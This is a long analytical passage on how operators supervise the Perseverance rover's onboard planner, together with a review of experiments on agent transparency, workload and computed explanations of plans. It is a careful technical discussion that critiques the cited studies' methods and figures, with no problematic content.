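Energy predictions also caused confusion. In March 2025, the mission was still using three unreconciled power models. The cautious model used on the ground tended to underestimate the rover's future battery charge. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, notes that this limits drive length, because operators must not plan for the battery to fall below 40 per cent.

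Operators found that they could use some of the hidden energy by marking activities as optional. The ground model does not count the energy for an optional activity, and the rover runs it if there is enough charge. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 per cent of optional activities ran, so they are more likely to run than the label suggests. Some of the resulting surprises were welcome. For example, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

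The planner can also appear to waste energy to someone who does not know that the battery must not charge beyond a limit. When the battery is full, the planner keeps the rover's computer awake to use up power.

The hardest behaviour to explain came from workarounds for heating. Engineers had to build these into the planner because of limits in the existing software and hardware, and the workarounds reduced the planner's margins, sometimes to less than zero. Users could not see the workarounds, so it sometimes seemed to them that the rover "doesn't obey the laws of physics".

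Hazelrig and colleagues write that experienced operators recognise a simple command error at once but not new kinds of failure, which can shake their confidence. They add that people tolerate the resulting sense of helplessness only because the planner's benefits are large.

### How Crosscheck explains a missing activity

Before operators send a plan, they see a predicted schedule from Copilot, a program on the ground that uses the same scheduling method as the rover. If Copilot leaves out an activity, operators need to know what to change. Agrawal and colleagues describe a tool for this called Crosscheck. It finds the point in the priority order where the activity stopped fitting, then identifies the constraints responsible.

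If the missing activity was 16th in the order, Crosscheck first reruns the scheduler with it in 8th place, after only seven others. The activity fits there, so Crosscheck tries 12th place, where it doesn't fit, then 10th, where it does, and 11th, where it doesn't. The activity originally in 10th place must therefore have taken the last suitable time. This binary search takes four runs, while trying the places one by one could have taken fifteen.

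The shortcut works only if an activity that fails in one place would also fail in every later place. This is usually true because each activity that goes first takes up room. It may not be true if the missing activity depends on others. For example, it might need the drill to be stowed, which either of two earlier activities could do. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until all the higher-priority activities that could satisfy it are in the trial schedule. Shared heating could in principle cause the same problem, because an earlier activity may warm a part that the missing one also needs.

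The activity that Crosscheck finds may not be the only cause. In the camera example with the ranking B, A, C, it would identify A as the reason C is missing, although removing B would help just as much. The operator can safely ignore tasks that the scheduler placed after the failing step, but not those it placed before.

Crosscheck then examines the permitted times at that step. Take an activity that lasts one hour and has three constraints:

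- The scientists want it between 9:00 and 11:00.
- It has to follow another activity and finish before the plan ends, which leaves 10:00 to 12:00.
- It cannot run during a radio pass from 10:00 to 11:00, which leaves 9:00 to 10:00 or 11:00 to 12:00.

Each constraint alone leaves at least an hour, so Crosscheck intersects them in pairs, which means keeping only the times that both constraints allow. If every pair leaves enough time, it goes on to groups of three:

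| Constraints | Time left |
|---|---|
| Scientists' window and order | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Scientists' window and radio pass | 9:00 to 10:00 |
| Order and radio pass | 11:00 to 12:00 |
| All three | None |

The smallest conflict set contains all three constraints, so checking them in pairs would not reveal it, as with the three camera tasks. Crosscheck stops at the first group size that produces a conflict and reports every conflict of that size. A larger, separate conflict may therefore appear only after the operator has fixed the smaller one. The paper's printed algorithm reverses the stopping condition, but its prose describes the method correctly.

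In the worst case, computing time grows roughly in proportion to *n* × 2ⁿ for *n* constraints, or O(*n*2ⁿ). There are 2ⁿ groups, and each can take up to *n* intersections because the algorithm does not save earlier results. Twenty constraints would take about 21 million steps. Crosscheck avoids this by first merging all constraints of the same type, such as all time windows or all equipment needs, which leaves seven types and at most 127 groups.

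Agrawal and colleagues mention a more efficient existing algorithm, QUICKXPLAIN, but the calculation was not slowing Crosscheck down. The largest conflict set they had seen in realistic plans had three members. This is within the limit of four related variables that Halford and colleagues found, so a person should be able to think such a conflict through once Crosscheck has found it.

A conflict set lists the constraints an operator could relax, and she has to choose among them. She usually cannot move a radio pass, and she cannot change an activity's need for the arm. Widening the scientists' time window is often the realistic option, but someone has to ask them whether a later observation would still be useful.

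Energy shortages need a different kind of explanation because they build up over many activities. Crosscheck lets the operator pick a time and see what has used energy up to then, starting with whatever used the most. In an example from the paper, preheats for driving and for the arm top the list. The scheduler had added both, so an operator who looked only at the activities people had requested would have missed them. The list also included activities from before the battery was last full, which could not have caused the shortage. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove these from the list.

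The science planners who tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions before the landing liked it, and they could usually tell from its notes alone what to change. People without a background in scheduling did not know some of the terms, such as "valid intervals", and users needed to know how Copilot works to understand the whole display. This feedback was informal, and Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately people diagnosed failures with and without the tool.

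Crosscheck explains the schedule that Copilot makes on the ground. On Mars, activities take more or less time than predicted, so the rover may drop different ones than the ground schedule omits. Sending a full record of its scheduling decisions would use too much of the radio link's capacity, so engineers rerun the scheduling code on Earth from the starting conditions that the rover recorded, as Reich and Chien describe.

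### How the team made the planner manageable

At first, the team made the planner behave more like the old sequence. Software added constraints to every plan to keep activities in order, limit how many ran at once and restrict how far they could shift. Waldram compares the schedule in this phase to an accordion, because activities could grow, shrink and move but not change order. In the NASA experiments, extra constraints made schedules harder for novices to build. On Perseverance, software handled the constraints. They reduced the number of schedules the rover could produce, which probably made its behaviour easier to predict.

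The restrictions also reduced the planner's benefit. Once the operators trusted the system, the team's main priority was to lift them. In the second phase, the planner could reorder activities within the users' constraints and add optional activities.

Some of the planner's features remain off, including aiming for a preferred start time, pausing an activity for a radio pass and handling more complicated dependencies. Waldram explains that they were not useful enough to justify the work of testing and supporting them. Connell and colleagues similarly conclude that more capabilities do not always make software better, because the operators' mental load also matters.

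The team automated other precautions. If a heated activity can shift by less than 15 minutes, a delay in heating may push it out of its window, so the planning software adds a helper activity that begins 20 minutes earlier and makes the rover wake up and start heating sooner. This uses extra energy, but operators do not have to spot the risk themselves. Hazelrig and colleagues preferred this to training the whole team in the details of the flight software, which they describe as a nightmare.

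Before sending a plan, operators run it through a simulator built from the rover's own software. The team now simulates the most likely day, approves the plan and reacts to real problems. The original idea was to simulate "the multiverse", meaning all the ways the day might go, and to prevent the bad ones. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that simulating the most likely day is generally enough, because the time windows, dependencies and heating rules leave few possible days that differ in important ways. The team also does not write plans that leave open whether the rover will drive or drill.

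Operators who approve such a plan still approve every schedule it permits, but a simulation of the most likely day shows them only one good example. In the experiments with formal rules, a few good examples were enough to mislead people. The simulator also has to use predicted temperatures and battery charge, so it may reschedule at different times from the rover.

The mission can accept this risk partly because the planner has limited powers. According to Gaines, it cannot change the times of radio contact, and it performs activities only by starting command sequences, as the old system did. The software checks that guard against human command errors also apply to the planner.

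Reich and Chien count 182 test cases and 59 problem reports from engineers' testing of the planner before it entered daily use. Engineers could not test every possible day, so they checked individual capabilities and converted hundreds of real plans from the rover's earlier operations for testing. They then gave the planner control on Mars three times between May and July 2023, at first for about 30 minutes with dummy activities and finally for a whole Martian day with real ones.

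More than 150 staff took a training course with over 10 hours of material, and in August 2023 the team rehearsed full planning shifts with a copy of the rover on Earth. For about six months, an expert on the onboard planner (OBP), called the OBP Chair, worked with the people who prepared plans and those who analysed the results. Other engineers then took over the expert's duties.

Operators still need to know what the rover has done before they can plan its next day, but they can no longer learn this from the plan they sent. Software called AutoRML therefore makes a copy of the plan with the latest times from the rover.

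### Anomalies and planning times

Waldram counts 25 anomalies related to the new system between October 2023 and March 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. The count is broad and includes anything new in operations. Six of the 25 involved failed activities. Waldram attributes three and a half of these to heating data, one and a half to flight software and one to a process on the ground. The halves presumably represent one anomaly with two causes. Heating was the most complicated part of the planner, and some of its data needed manual review, which was prone to error.

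Gaines counts only flaws in the planner's flight software and finds five in the first year. Two of them led to the loss of an activity. In one case the planner failed to schedule an activity, and in the other the rover rejected a plan file that had arrived by an unusual route.

None of these anomalies made the team abandon the planner. The team had agreed in advance to reconsider using it if planning shifts repeatedly ran long or if there was any problem with heating, however slight. Up to early 2025, the team had gone back to master sequences only for a software update and for the period when Mars was behind the Sun.

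Hazelrig and colleagues report that planning a single Martian day takes less than 6 hours, about an hour less than when the planner was introduced. Waldram gives an average of 6.5 hours, which is compatible with their figure if plans for several days take longer. Both figures are above the mission's goal of 5 hours. The planner may not be the reason for the improvement, since the team's tools and experience improved over the same period.

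### What the record can show

People have operated Perseverance, a complex and valuable machine, for more than two years with a planner that makes a new schedule about 16 times a day. The JPL accounts do not establish how well operators understand those schedules, because they contain no measurements of workload or situation awareness and no test of whether operators could predict what the rover would do.

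Reich and Chien write that the small number of anomalies validates the operators' trust. It is good evidence that the operators were right to trust the rover with its own schedule. But it is little evidence of how well they understood the rover, because several layers of protection could keep it safe even if they often misjudged what it would do next.

The planner's benefits are also hard to measure, because no second rover followed master sequences over the same ground. Gaines reports that the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving in its first year, but this has to be an estimate, since it depends on how far the rover would have driven without the planner. The estimate is plausible for drives that started earlier than a fixed sequence would have allowed. Total distance is a worse guide, because other factors could affect it more than the planner did. *Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone,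 Verma and colleagues, describes two such factors: slopes so slippery that the rover had to abandon some drives, and an update to its driving software in August 2025.

The operators were unusually well prepared. They had used Copilot since the landing in 2021, could ask the planner's designers for help, and had hours to review each plan. A company could not expect the same results if its staff had taken only a short course and their planner revised its plan every few seconds.

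Maimone and colleagues report that between September 2024 and December 2025, the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill lost 25 people, which reduced its size by 53 per cent, and that the mission replaced only 40 per cent of them. The planner stayed in use, so it does not seem to depend on everyone who was there when it was introduced. This is weak evidence, because the team is only one of several and many experts remained. A better test would be to ask newly trained operators to predict a day's schedule before the rover carried it out, then compare their predictions with the actual times, which the mission already collects.

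## Whether showing the planner's reasoning helps or overloads

Perseverance sometimes confused its operators because they could not see the heating workarounds in its planner. One possible remedy is transparency, which means showing operators a system's plans, reasons, expected results or uncertainty. Researchers disagree about how this should affect workload, and *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* explains both predictions. Extra information may take effort to process, especially if it comes as long descriptions or complicated animations. But it may also save effort, because people don't have to guess the cause of a problem when the robot reports it.

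Both predictions can be right about the same display. Suppose a drone's operator sees a reason for every plan and takes 3 seconds to read it. Without the reasons, one plan in twenty would puzzle her, and she would need 40 seconds to work it out. Over twenty plans, she spends 60 seconds reading and saves 40. If one plan in ten would puzzle her, she saves 80. In general, permanently displayed reasons save time if

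*p* × *g* > *r*,

where *p* is the share of plans that would puzzle her, *g* is the time she would spend guessing about each of those, and *r* is the time she takes to read one reason. The formula leaves out errors, and a reason might reveal a mistake in a plan that did not puzzle her at all. It also assumes that she reads every reason, which people do not always do.

### Three levels of transparency

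Many experiments use the situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. Its three levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, describe the model and a display based on it, for a small robot vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot:

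| Level | What the operator sees | Display for the robot vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and plan | The robot on its route, with green, yellow or red icons for its battery, mechanical condition, perception and communications |
| 2 | Its reasons, including the constraints it considered | Red and green zones on the map for shelling, terrain and radio reception |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | A second set of icons for the robot's expected condition at the end of the route, and zones whose opacity depends on how certain the information is |

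For the delivery drone with two parcels, level 1 could be "returning home", and level 2 could add that the estimated charge is 39.92 per cent, just below the limit of 40. Level 3 might add that there is a 48 per cent chance that the charge is actually above the limit, which the operator could not work out from the first two levels.

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) argues that the model needs to cover information flowing both ways once machines act more like teammates. The paper applies the model to the robot vehicle, to software that mediates between a person and several robots, and to software that recommends plans.

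Level 3 combines predictions with uncertainty, although the two could affect people differently. Experiments also usually add each level to the ones before it. If people do worse with the fullest display, it is hard to tell whether the predictions, the uncertainty or the amount of information is the cause.

### Seventeen experiments

The broadest evidence comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They looked for experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work, and 17 of the 1,575 papers they screened met their criteria. Overall, transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload, but the results varied with what people had to do:

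| Task | Papers | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the system's proposals | 6 | Only one measured it, with mixed results | No change | More correct decisions in three, no effect in one; response times mixed |
| Supervising, and stepping in when necessary | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment |
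| Monitoring only | 6 | Mostly unchanged | Mixed | Hardly measured |

The results for judging proposals are the most relevant to plan review. In two similar experiments, software proposed ways to defend a base with unmanned land, sea and air vehicles, and participants chose the best plan. In studies of this kind, people with more transparent displays were better at accepting correct proposals and at rejecting incorrect ones. The improvement in rejecting incorrect proposals is important because a display that only made people more likely to agree would have led them to accept more bad plans too.

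Some displays replaced guesswork. In one pair of studies, drones told their operators what they could still do, with messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". With these messages, operators had better awareness and a lower workload. In another study, a robot already reported what it saw and which way it was turning. Adding that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision" did not improve awareness, presumably because people had already worked that out. In terms of the formula above, the added explanation took time to read but saved little guesswork.

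These findings are less solid than one might expect from their number. The studies had between 10 and 176 participants, and in twelve of the papers the participants were not experts in the work they simulated. Only five papers measured awareness, workload and performance together. The papers also reported their statistics too differently for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect size, so they could count how many studies found an improvement but could not estimate how large it typically was.

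### Navigators and an autonomous ship

In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 professional ship's navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information they need, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators.

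The experiment used sixteen traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally lowered their awareness, but with enough transparency they still understood the system's reasoning. However, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning.

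The navigators' reported workload did not rise, possibly because the questionnaire was too insensitive to detect a change, although it did detect higher workload when the traffic was complex. The effect of transparency may have been smaller than that of traffic, or reading the reasons may have added about as much effort as it saved in guessing. The navigators may also have taken a few more seconds over each decision instead of thinking harder, and so may not have felt any busier.

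Those seconds matter when an operator supervises several vehicles. In the earlier fan-out example, each vehicle worked alone for 8 minutes and then needed 2 minutes of attention, so one operator could manage five. If reading the reasons lengthened each interaction to 2.5 minutes, she could manage only four (8/2.5 + 1 = 4.2), even if she rated her workload the same. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with transparency in time-critical work.

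People who have seen a system's reasoning on the screen have an obvious advantage when researchers ask them to explain it. The gain in awareness therefore shows that navigators could find and understand the information, but not that they would catch more of the system's mistakes.

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports less consistent results with displays for the same kind of system. Participants preferred the layers of information that helped them anticipate events, but the layers did not improve all levels of awareness, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. People who see a tidy explanation may be less inclined to work out an answer themselves.

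### Reasons and wrong advice

Seeing a planner's reasons can make people more or less critical of its suggestions, depending partly on what else they know. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles. Software sometimes suggested a different route, and some of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers measured complacency by counting how often people accepted the wrong suggestions.

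In the first experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the suggested alternative. Seeing the software's reasons made them less complacent. When the researchers added further information that was ambiguous, complacency returned, performance fell, and participants' trust matched the software's reliability less well. The extra information seems to have discouraged them from checking, rather than simply slowing them down as the overload prediction might suggest.

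In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the software's reasons had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals seemed to matter more. This makes sense if reasons are useful mainly as a substitute for facts the operator lacks, because someone who can compare the routes herself has less need to know why the software prefers one.

These results suggest that a planner's display should include an additional item only if the operator can use it. She can compare "Estimated charge 39.92 per cent, limit 40" with other readings. "Confidence: medium" is harder to use if nobody has explained what counts as medium or how she should respond. She may then leave the decision to the software because she assumes the rating is meaningful, even though she can't interpret it.

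### Information that people do not use

The US Army tested the display for the robot vehicle on 45 students in three groups of 15. The first group saw only the current status (level 1), the second also saw the zones (level 2), and the third also saw the predictions and uncertainty (level 3). As the robot moved along its route, the simulation stopped repeatedly to ask questions, and each student answered every question 18 times. Some of the results were:

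| | Level 1 | Levels 1–2 | Levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |

The "why" question shows by far the largest difference. Boyce and colleagues left it out when they compared all three groups, because the first group had not seen the information needed to answer it. That was fair to the students, but it removed the question that seeing the planner's reasons was most likely to help them answer.

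The display had a statistically significant effect on the combined answers to the retained questions (*p* = 0.014) and accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in the combined scores (η² = 0.37). But the three groups' average scores were 78, 78 and 76 per cent, and no single question showed a significant difference. The groups may have been good at slightly different things. Showing predictions and uncertainty gave no detectable advantage over showing the zones alone.

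The students' comments suggest why. When Boyce and colleagues asked the third group which parts of the display they had used or found useful, twelve named the current status icons, three named the zones, and none named the predictions or the uncertainty. Students with the fullest display had mostly relied on the information that the first group had. In the second group, eleven students named the zones. Adding the predictions and uncertainty may therefore have drawn students away from the zones, although with 15 students per group this is only tentative.

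The students also had little reason to look ahead, because they could not redirect the robot even if they knew its battery would be low at the end of the route. An operator who can change the plan might find the same prediction useful. Most of the review's inconclusive results likewise came from experiments where people only monitored a system.

### What a questionnaire can miss

The workload scores in the Army study did not differ significantly between groups, but this is weak evidence that the extra information did not add to workload. The scores varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. With 15 people per group, two averages would have had to differ by about 13 points to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the experiment could not have detected a rise of 4 points, such as the one between the second group and the third. Boyce and colleagues say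 that the study is best treated as a pilot.

An average NASA-TLX score can also hide changes in the six ratings it combines. If reading the planner's reasoning raises the effort rating by 12 points and fewer surprises lower the frustration rating by 12, the unweighted average stays the same. In one of the two papers in the review that found a higher workload, the increase came mainly from the physical demand rating. The researchers thought that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

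The other paper used eye tracking and found that people looked at the display for longer at a time when it contained more information. This suggests they were processing more, though it could also mean they were interested. A different study in the review measured eye movements and found no change. The choice of method also affects situation awareness scores. In one study, transparency improved people's scores on SAGAT questions but not their ratings of their own awareness.

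### Where the information appears

Nuclear plant operators have some of the most crowded displays. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports three experiments on transparency in control rooms. According to the review, the participants were licensed operators.

In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual components, and the display showed its activity next to those components. Operators could also consult more detailed displays and heard spoken information about what the automation was doing. With this help, they reported a lower workload, responded faster to problems, noticed more of them and completed more of their goals. Their self-rated awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages could include why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

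In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, such as starting the plant from cold. Two extra displays showed which step it was on, what it had done, what it would do next and whether there were any alerts. This time, transparency did not improve operators' awareness, workload or success in achieving goals. They also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often.

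Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the third experiment also changed what the automation did, so it cannot show that the position of the information was responsible. The first two experiments also had some separate displays. To settle the question, researchers would have to show the same information about the same automation in different places.

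The third experiment is still the closest to autonomous planning, because the automation worked through a sequence of actions on its own. An operator in that position has to follow both the plan and the world it is meant to change. A screen that explains the plan very well could make her worse at noticing that something has gone wrong in the world.

### A panel for busy pilots

A newer experiment tested transparency under strong time pressure. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) gave 24 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks in a simple cockpit simulation: watching warning lights, responding to radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated how busy the aviators were and decided when to take over a task or hand one back.

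Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, an extra panel showed the estimated workload over the last 10 seconds, a forecast for the next 5, and the thresholds at which the software would act. The panel also gave the aviators some influence over how the software made decisions. Separately, the researchers varied whether the software only suggested a change or made it automatically.

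Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and lowered situation awareness. They recommend hiding such information by default in demanding flight and letting pilots call it up when they want it. Their own averages do not support this so clearly:

| | Without panel | With panel |
|---|---|---|
| Workload after each session (NASA-TLX) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload during the session, from 1 to 10 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
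| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Awareness: understanding the situation | 78% | 70% |
| Awareness: anticipating what comes next | 29% | 63% |

The aviators did not feel significantly busier with the panel. The conclusion about workload comes from ten combined measures, of which multitasking efficiency differed the most (partial η² = 0.92, an extremely large effect). In the published table, the researchers reversed the sign of all performance scores so that higher numbers always meant more workload. With the original signs restored, as above, the aviators multitasked more efficiently with the panel and did slightly better at watching the lights.

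With the panel, the average awareness scores got worse for understanding but more than doubled for anticipation, although the report describes both as better without it. Unless the table contains an error, the panel had one clear drawback and at least one large benefit. The experiment therefore does little to support a general rule that pilots should not see such information.

Understanding fell mostly when the software acted without asking. In those sessions, the average score was 70 per cent without the panel and 57 per cent with it. When the aviators made the decision, it fell only from 85 to 82 per cent. Who made the decision mattered more than the panel did, with scores about 20 points higher when the aviators decided. Part of this difference may come from the questions, one of which asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. People probably remember that better if they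 flipped the switches themselves.

The aviators had much less freedom than the navigators to take time getting information, because the circle kept drifting and they kept using fuel while they looked at the panel. An operator who reviews a rover's plan for hours before sending it is more like the navigators, and one who receives a new plan every 30 seconds while tracking targets is more like the aviators. The same explanation could suit the first operator and distract the second.

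### The "transparency paradox" as a theory

In *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, Margondai and Mouloua (2026) propose a mathematical theory of when explanations stop helping. They suggest that an explanation prompts a person to question her own judgement, which uses up mental resources. If this happens too much, she gradually loses her sense of control, which they call autonomy, and eventually stops using the AI.

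In the model, autonomy *A* starts at 1 and drifts up or down at a rate that depends on the level of information *I*, on a scale from 0 to 5:

*μ*(*I*) = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*².

At level 1 the rate is +0.04, so autonomy tends to grow. At level 4 it is −0.26, so autonomy shrinks. The rate changes sign at about 1.5. Attention also fluctuates at random, with a volatility *σ* of 0.2. A person gives up when her autonomy falls to a boundary *B*, which is lower for people who can hold more items in working memory:

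*B* = 0.9 − 0.1 × (number of items).

Someone who can hold four items therefore gives up at 0.5. At information level 4, the average time until she does so is

ln(1/*B*) / (½*σ*² − *μ*) = ln 2 / (0.02 + 0.26) ≈ 2.5.

Margondai and Mouloua count one unit as ten minutes, so she would last about 25 minutes. Someone who can hold six items would last about 43 minutes. The model implies that software should offer more information when a person feels in control and less when they are running low. In simulations, this policy scored 7.8 for decision quality, compared with 6.4 for maximum information and 4.1 for none, but 47 per cent of the simulated users still gave up.

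Margondai and Mouloua simulated all of these people, 5,000 for each condition. They chose the parameters to fit earlier research and compared the results with their own formulas. They describe the close match as validation, but it only confirms that the simulation follows the equations, not that real people behave this way. An experiment with human participants is under way.

The central idea, that decisions first improve and then get worse as information increases, is also an assumption of the model and not one of its discoveries. The details are not settled either. The paper puts the best level of information at about 2, but its printed formula for decision quality,

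*Q* = 10 × *I* × exp(−0.04*I*²),

has its peak at about 3.5.

Existing experiments neither confirm nor refute the theory. Only two papers in the 2022 review found higher workload with more transparency, which counts against a strong version of the theory. But the other displays might all have been below the critical level, and it is unclear where a map with red and green zones would fall on a scale from 0 to 5. The theory also predicts that the same display can help at first and do harm later. The aviators' ten-minute sessions were too short to test this, because even at level 4 the average person in the model lasts more than 20 minutes.

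The model also predicts the wrong outcome for people who supervise planners. Its users can stop using the AI when they have had enough, but an operator on shift usually cannot work without the planner. If she loses her sense of control, she may keep approving plans without reading the reasons for them.

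## Explanations computed in answer to an operator's question

The designer of a permanent display has to guess which parts of a plan will puzzle people. Software can instead wait for the operator to ask a question and then compute the answer, as Crosscheck does when an activity is missing from the rover's schedule. The operator reads only what she asked for, but she has to notice that something is odd before she can ask.

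### Why this plan and not that one

A contrastive explanation answers "why this plan and not that one?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to compute one with an ordinary planner. Its example is a warehouse where six shelves stand in a ring. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to take pallet 1 from shelf 3 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can store a pallet there, and it can't do this while holding a pallet. The robots cannot be at the same shelf at once.

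In the original plan, Tom sets up both shelves and Jerry moves both pallets. An operator might wonder why Tom, who passes shelf 6 early on, does not take pallet 2 along. The software answers in five steps:

1. The operator asks why Tom does not load pallet 2 at shelf 6.
2. The software turns her question into a constraint: at some point, Tom must load pallet 2 at shelf 6.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning problem. To do this, it creates a new fact, "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", makes that fact an effect of the loading action, and adds it to the goal.
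4. The planner solves the altered problem.
5. The software shows the two plans together and highlights the differences in their actions and costs.

| | Original plan | Plan with the added constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Sets up shelves 6 and 1, then moves out of the way | Sets up shelves 6 and 1, goes back to shelf 6, takes pallet 2 to shelf 1 |
| Jerry | Takes pallet 1 to shelf 6, then pallet 2 to shelf 1 | Takes pallet 1 to shelf 5, waits, then takes it to shelf 6 |
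| Pallet 1 arrives | 12.5 | 23.5 |
| Pallet 2 arrives | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Cost (total time) | 20.0 | 23.5 |

The operator's idea would make the plan 3.5 time units longer. Tom cannot take pallet 2 on the first visit to shelf 6, because shelf 1 is not ready and Tom could not set it up while holding a pallet. When Tom comes back for the pallet, Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 for 11 time units until shelf 6 is free. The software shows only what differs between the plans, so the operator has to work out why.

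The constraint depends on the operator's question. If the operator asks why the plan contains an action, the software forbids that action. If the operator asks why the plan uses action A at a certain point and not action B, the software keeps the plan up to that point, replaces A with B and has the planner work out the rest.

A constraint can fail to capture what the operator meant. In another example from the same paper, a user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4. The planner sends Tom to set up shelf 4 and then continues much as before. This satisfies the constraint, but the action contributes nothing to the goal, and the user still does not know whether setting up the shelf could have been useful.

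Sometimes the altered plan is better than the original, because planners often stop before they find the best plan. Krarup and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems with randomly generated questions, and in one case the altered plan was about a third shorter than the original. An operator who asks about a plan may therefore discover that it is weak, as well as learn more about it.

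The planner may also find no plan for the altered problem. This happened in 86 of 840 tests, in which the planner had three minutes, or six for one hard problem. The software then reports only the failure. Sarwar points out that for systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a moving car, a failed search does not show that no plan exists. An operator who assumes it does may give up on a good idea. The thesis proposes a separate analysis to prove that no plan exists.

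Answers came quickly enough for a conversation, with the median question adding less than four seconds to the planning time on every problem tested. When the researchers asked twelve questions in a row and kept all the earlier constraints, the planner still found a plan after the twelfth question for 20 of 30 problems.

### What people ask, and whether the answers satisfy them

To find out what people want to know about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans: a family crossing a river, a parcel delivery, and a robot arranging objects. The participants, none of whom worked in planning, asked 168 questions:

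| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action? | 75 |
| Why does it use this action here and not that one? | 35 |
| Why does it leave out this action? | 17 |
| Why does this action happen at this time? | 14 |
| Why do these actions happen in this order? | 10 |
| Other questions, which the method cannot answer | 17 |

The researchers conclude that about 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive, but that is true only if "Why did you do A?" counts as short for "Why did you do A instead of not doing it?" Only 35 questions named another action that the person had expected. The paper retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Software that fills in the unstated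 alternative in a question can also choose the wrong one.

In a second study, 20 people used the software to understand the warehouse plan. Ten saw the two plans with the differences highlighted, and ten saw them without highlighting. The group with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average, and the other group asked 3.7. On a five-point questionnaire about how satisfying the explanations were, the median answer was 4 with highlighting and 3 without.

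Krarup and colleagues report a highly significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.0000001). Their test could not give a p-value this small with 20 independent observations, so they presumably counted each person's answers to the various statements separately. The study measured whether participants felt that they understood the plan, not whether they actually did. Since both groups could ask questions and see alternative plans, it shows that people like highlighting, but not that contrastive explanations are better than none.

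### Correcting the operator's picture of the problem

Comparing two plans does not help much if the operator is wrong about what the robot can do. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that the software should correct her picture of the problem instead. In model reconciliation, the software looks for the smallest set of corrections after which the robot's plan is the best one in her picture too. If *M* is her picture, *E* the set of corrections and π the robot's plan, then *E* must satisfy

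cost of π in (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M* + *E*),

and no smaller set may do so.

Their example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The operator expects it to pick up the block and go. Her picture lacks three facts:

- Arm rule: the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves.
- Torso rule: it must lower its torso before it moves.
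- Tucking effect: tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

Three facts can be combined in eight ways. If every action costs the same, the operator would expect these plans between picking up the block and putting it down:

| Facts the operator knows | Best plan in her picture | Is the robot's plan (tuck, move) best? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Move | No |
| Arm rule | Tuck, move | Yes |
| Torso rule | Crouch, move | No |
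| Tucking effect | Move | No |
| Arm rule, torso rule | Tuck, crouch, move | No |
| Arm rule, tucking effect | Tuck, move | Yes |
| Torso rule, tucking effect | Crouch or tuck, move | Yes, but crouching is as good |
| All three | Tuck, move | Yes |

The software therefore has to tell her only the arm rule. This explanation is short and true, but it can stop working if she later learns the torso rule from a colleague. The plan will then make less sense to her than it did before. She will think it is missing a crouch, because she does not know the third fact, that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

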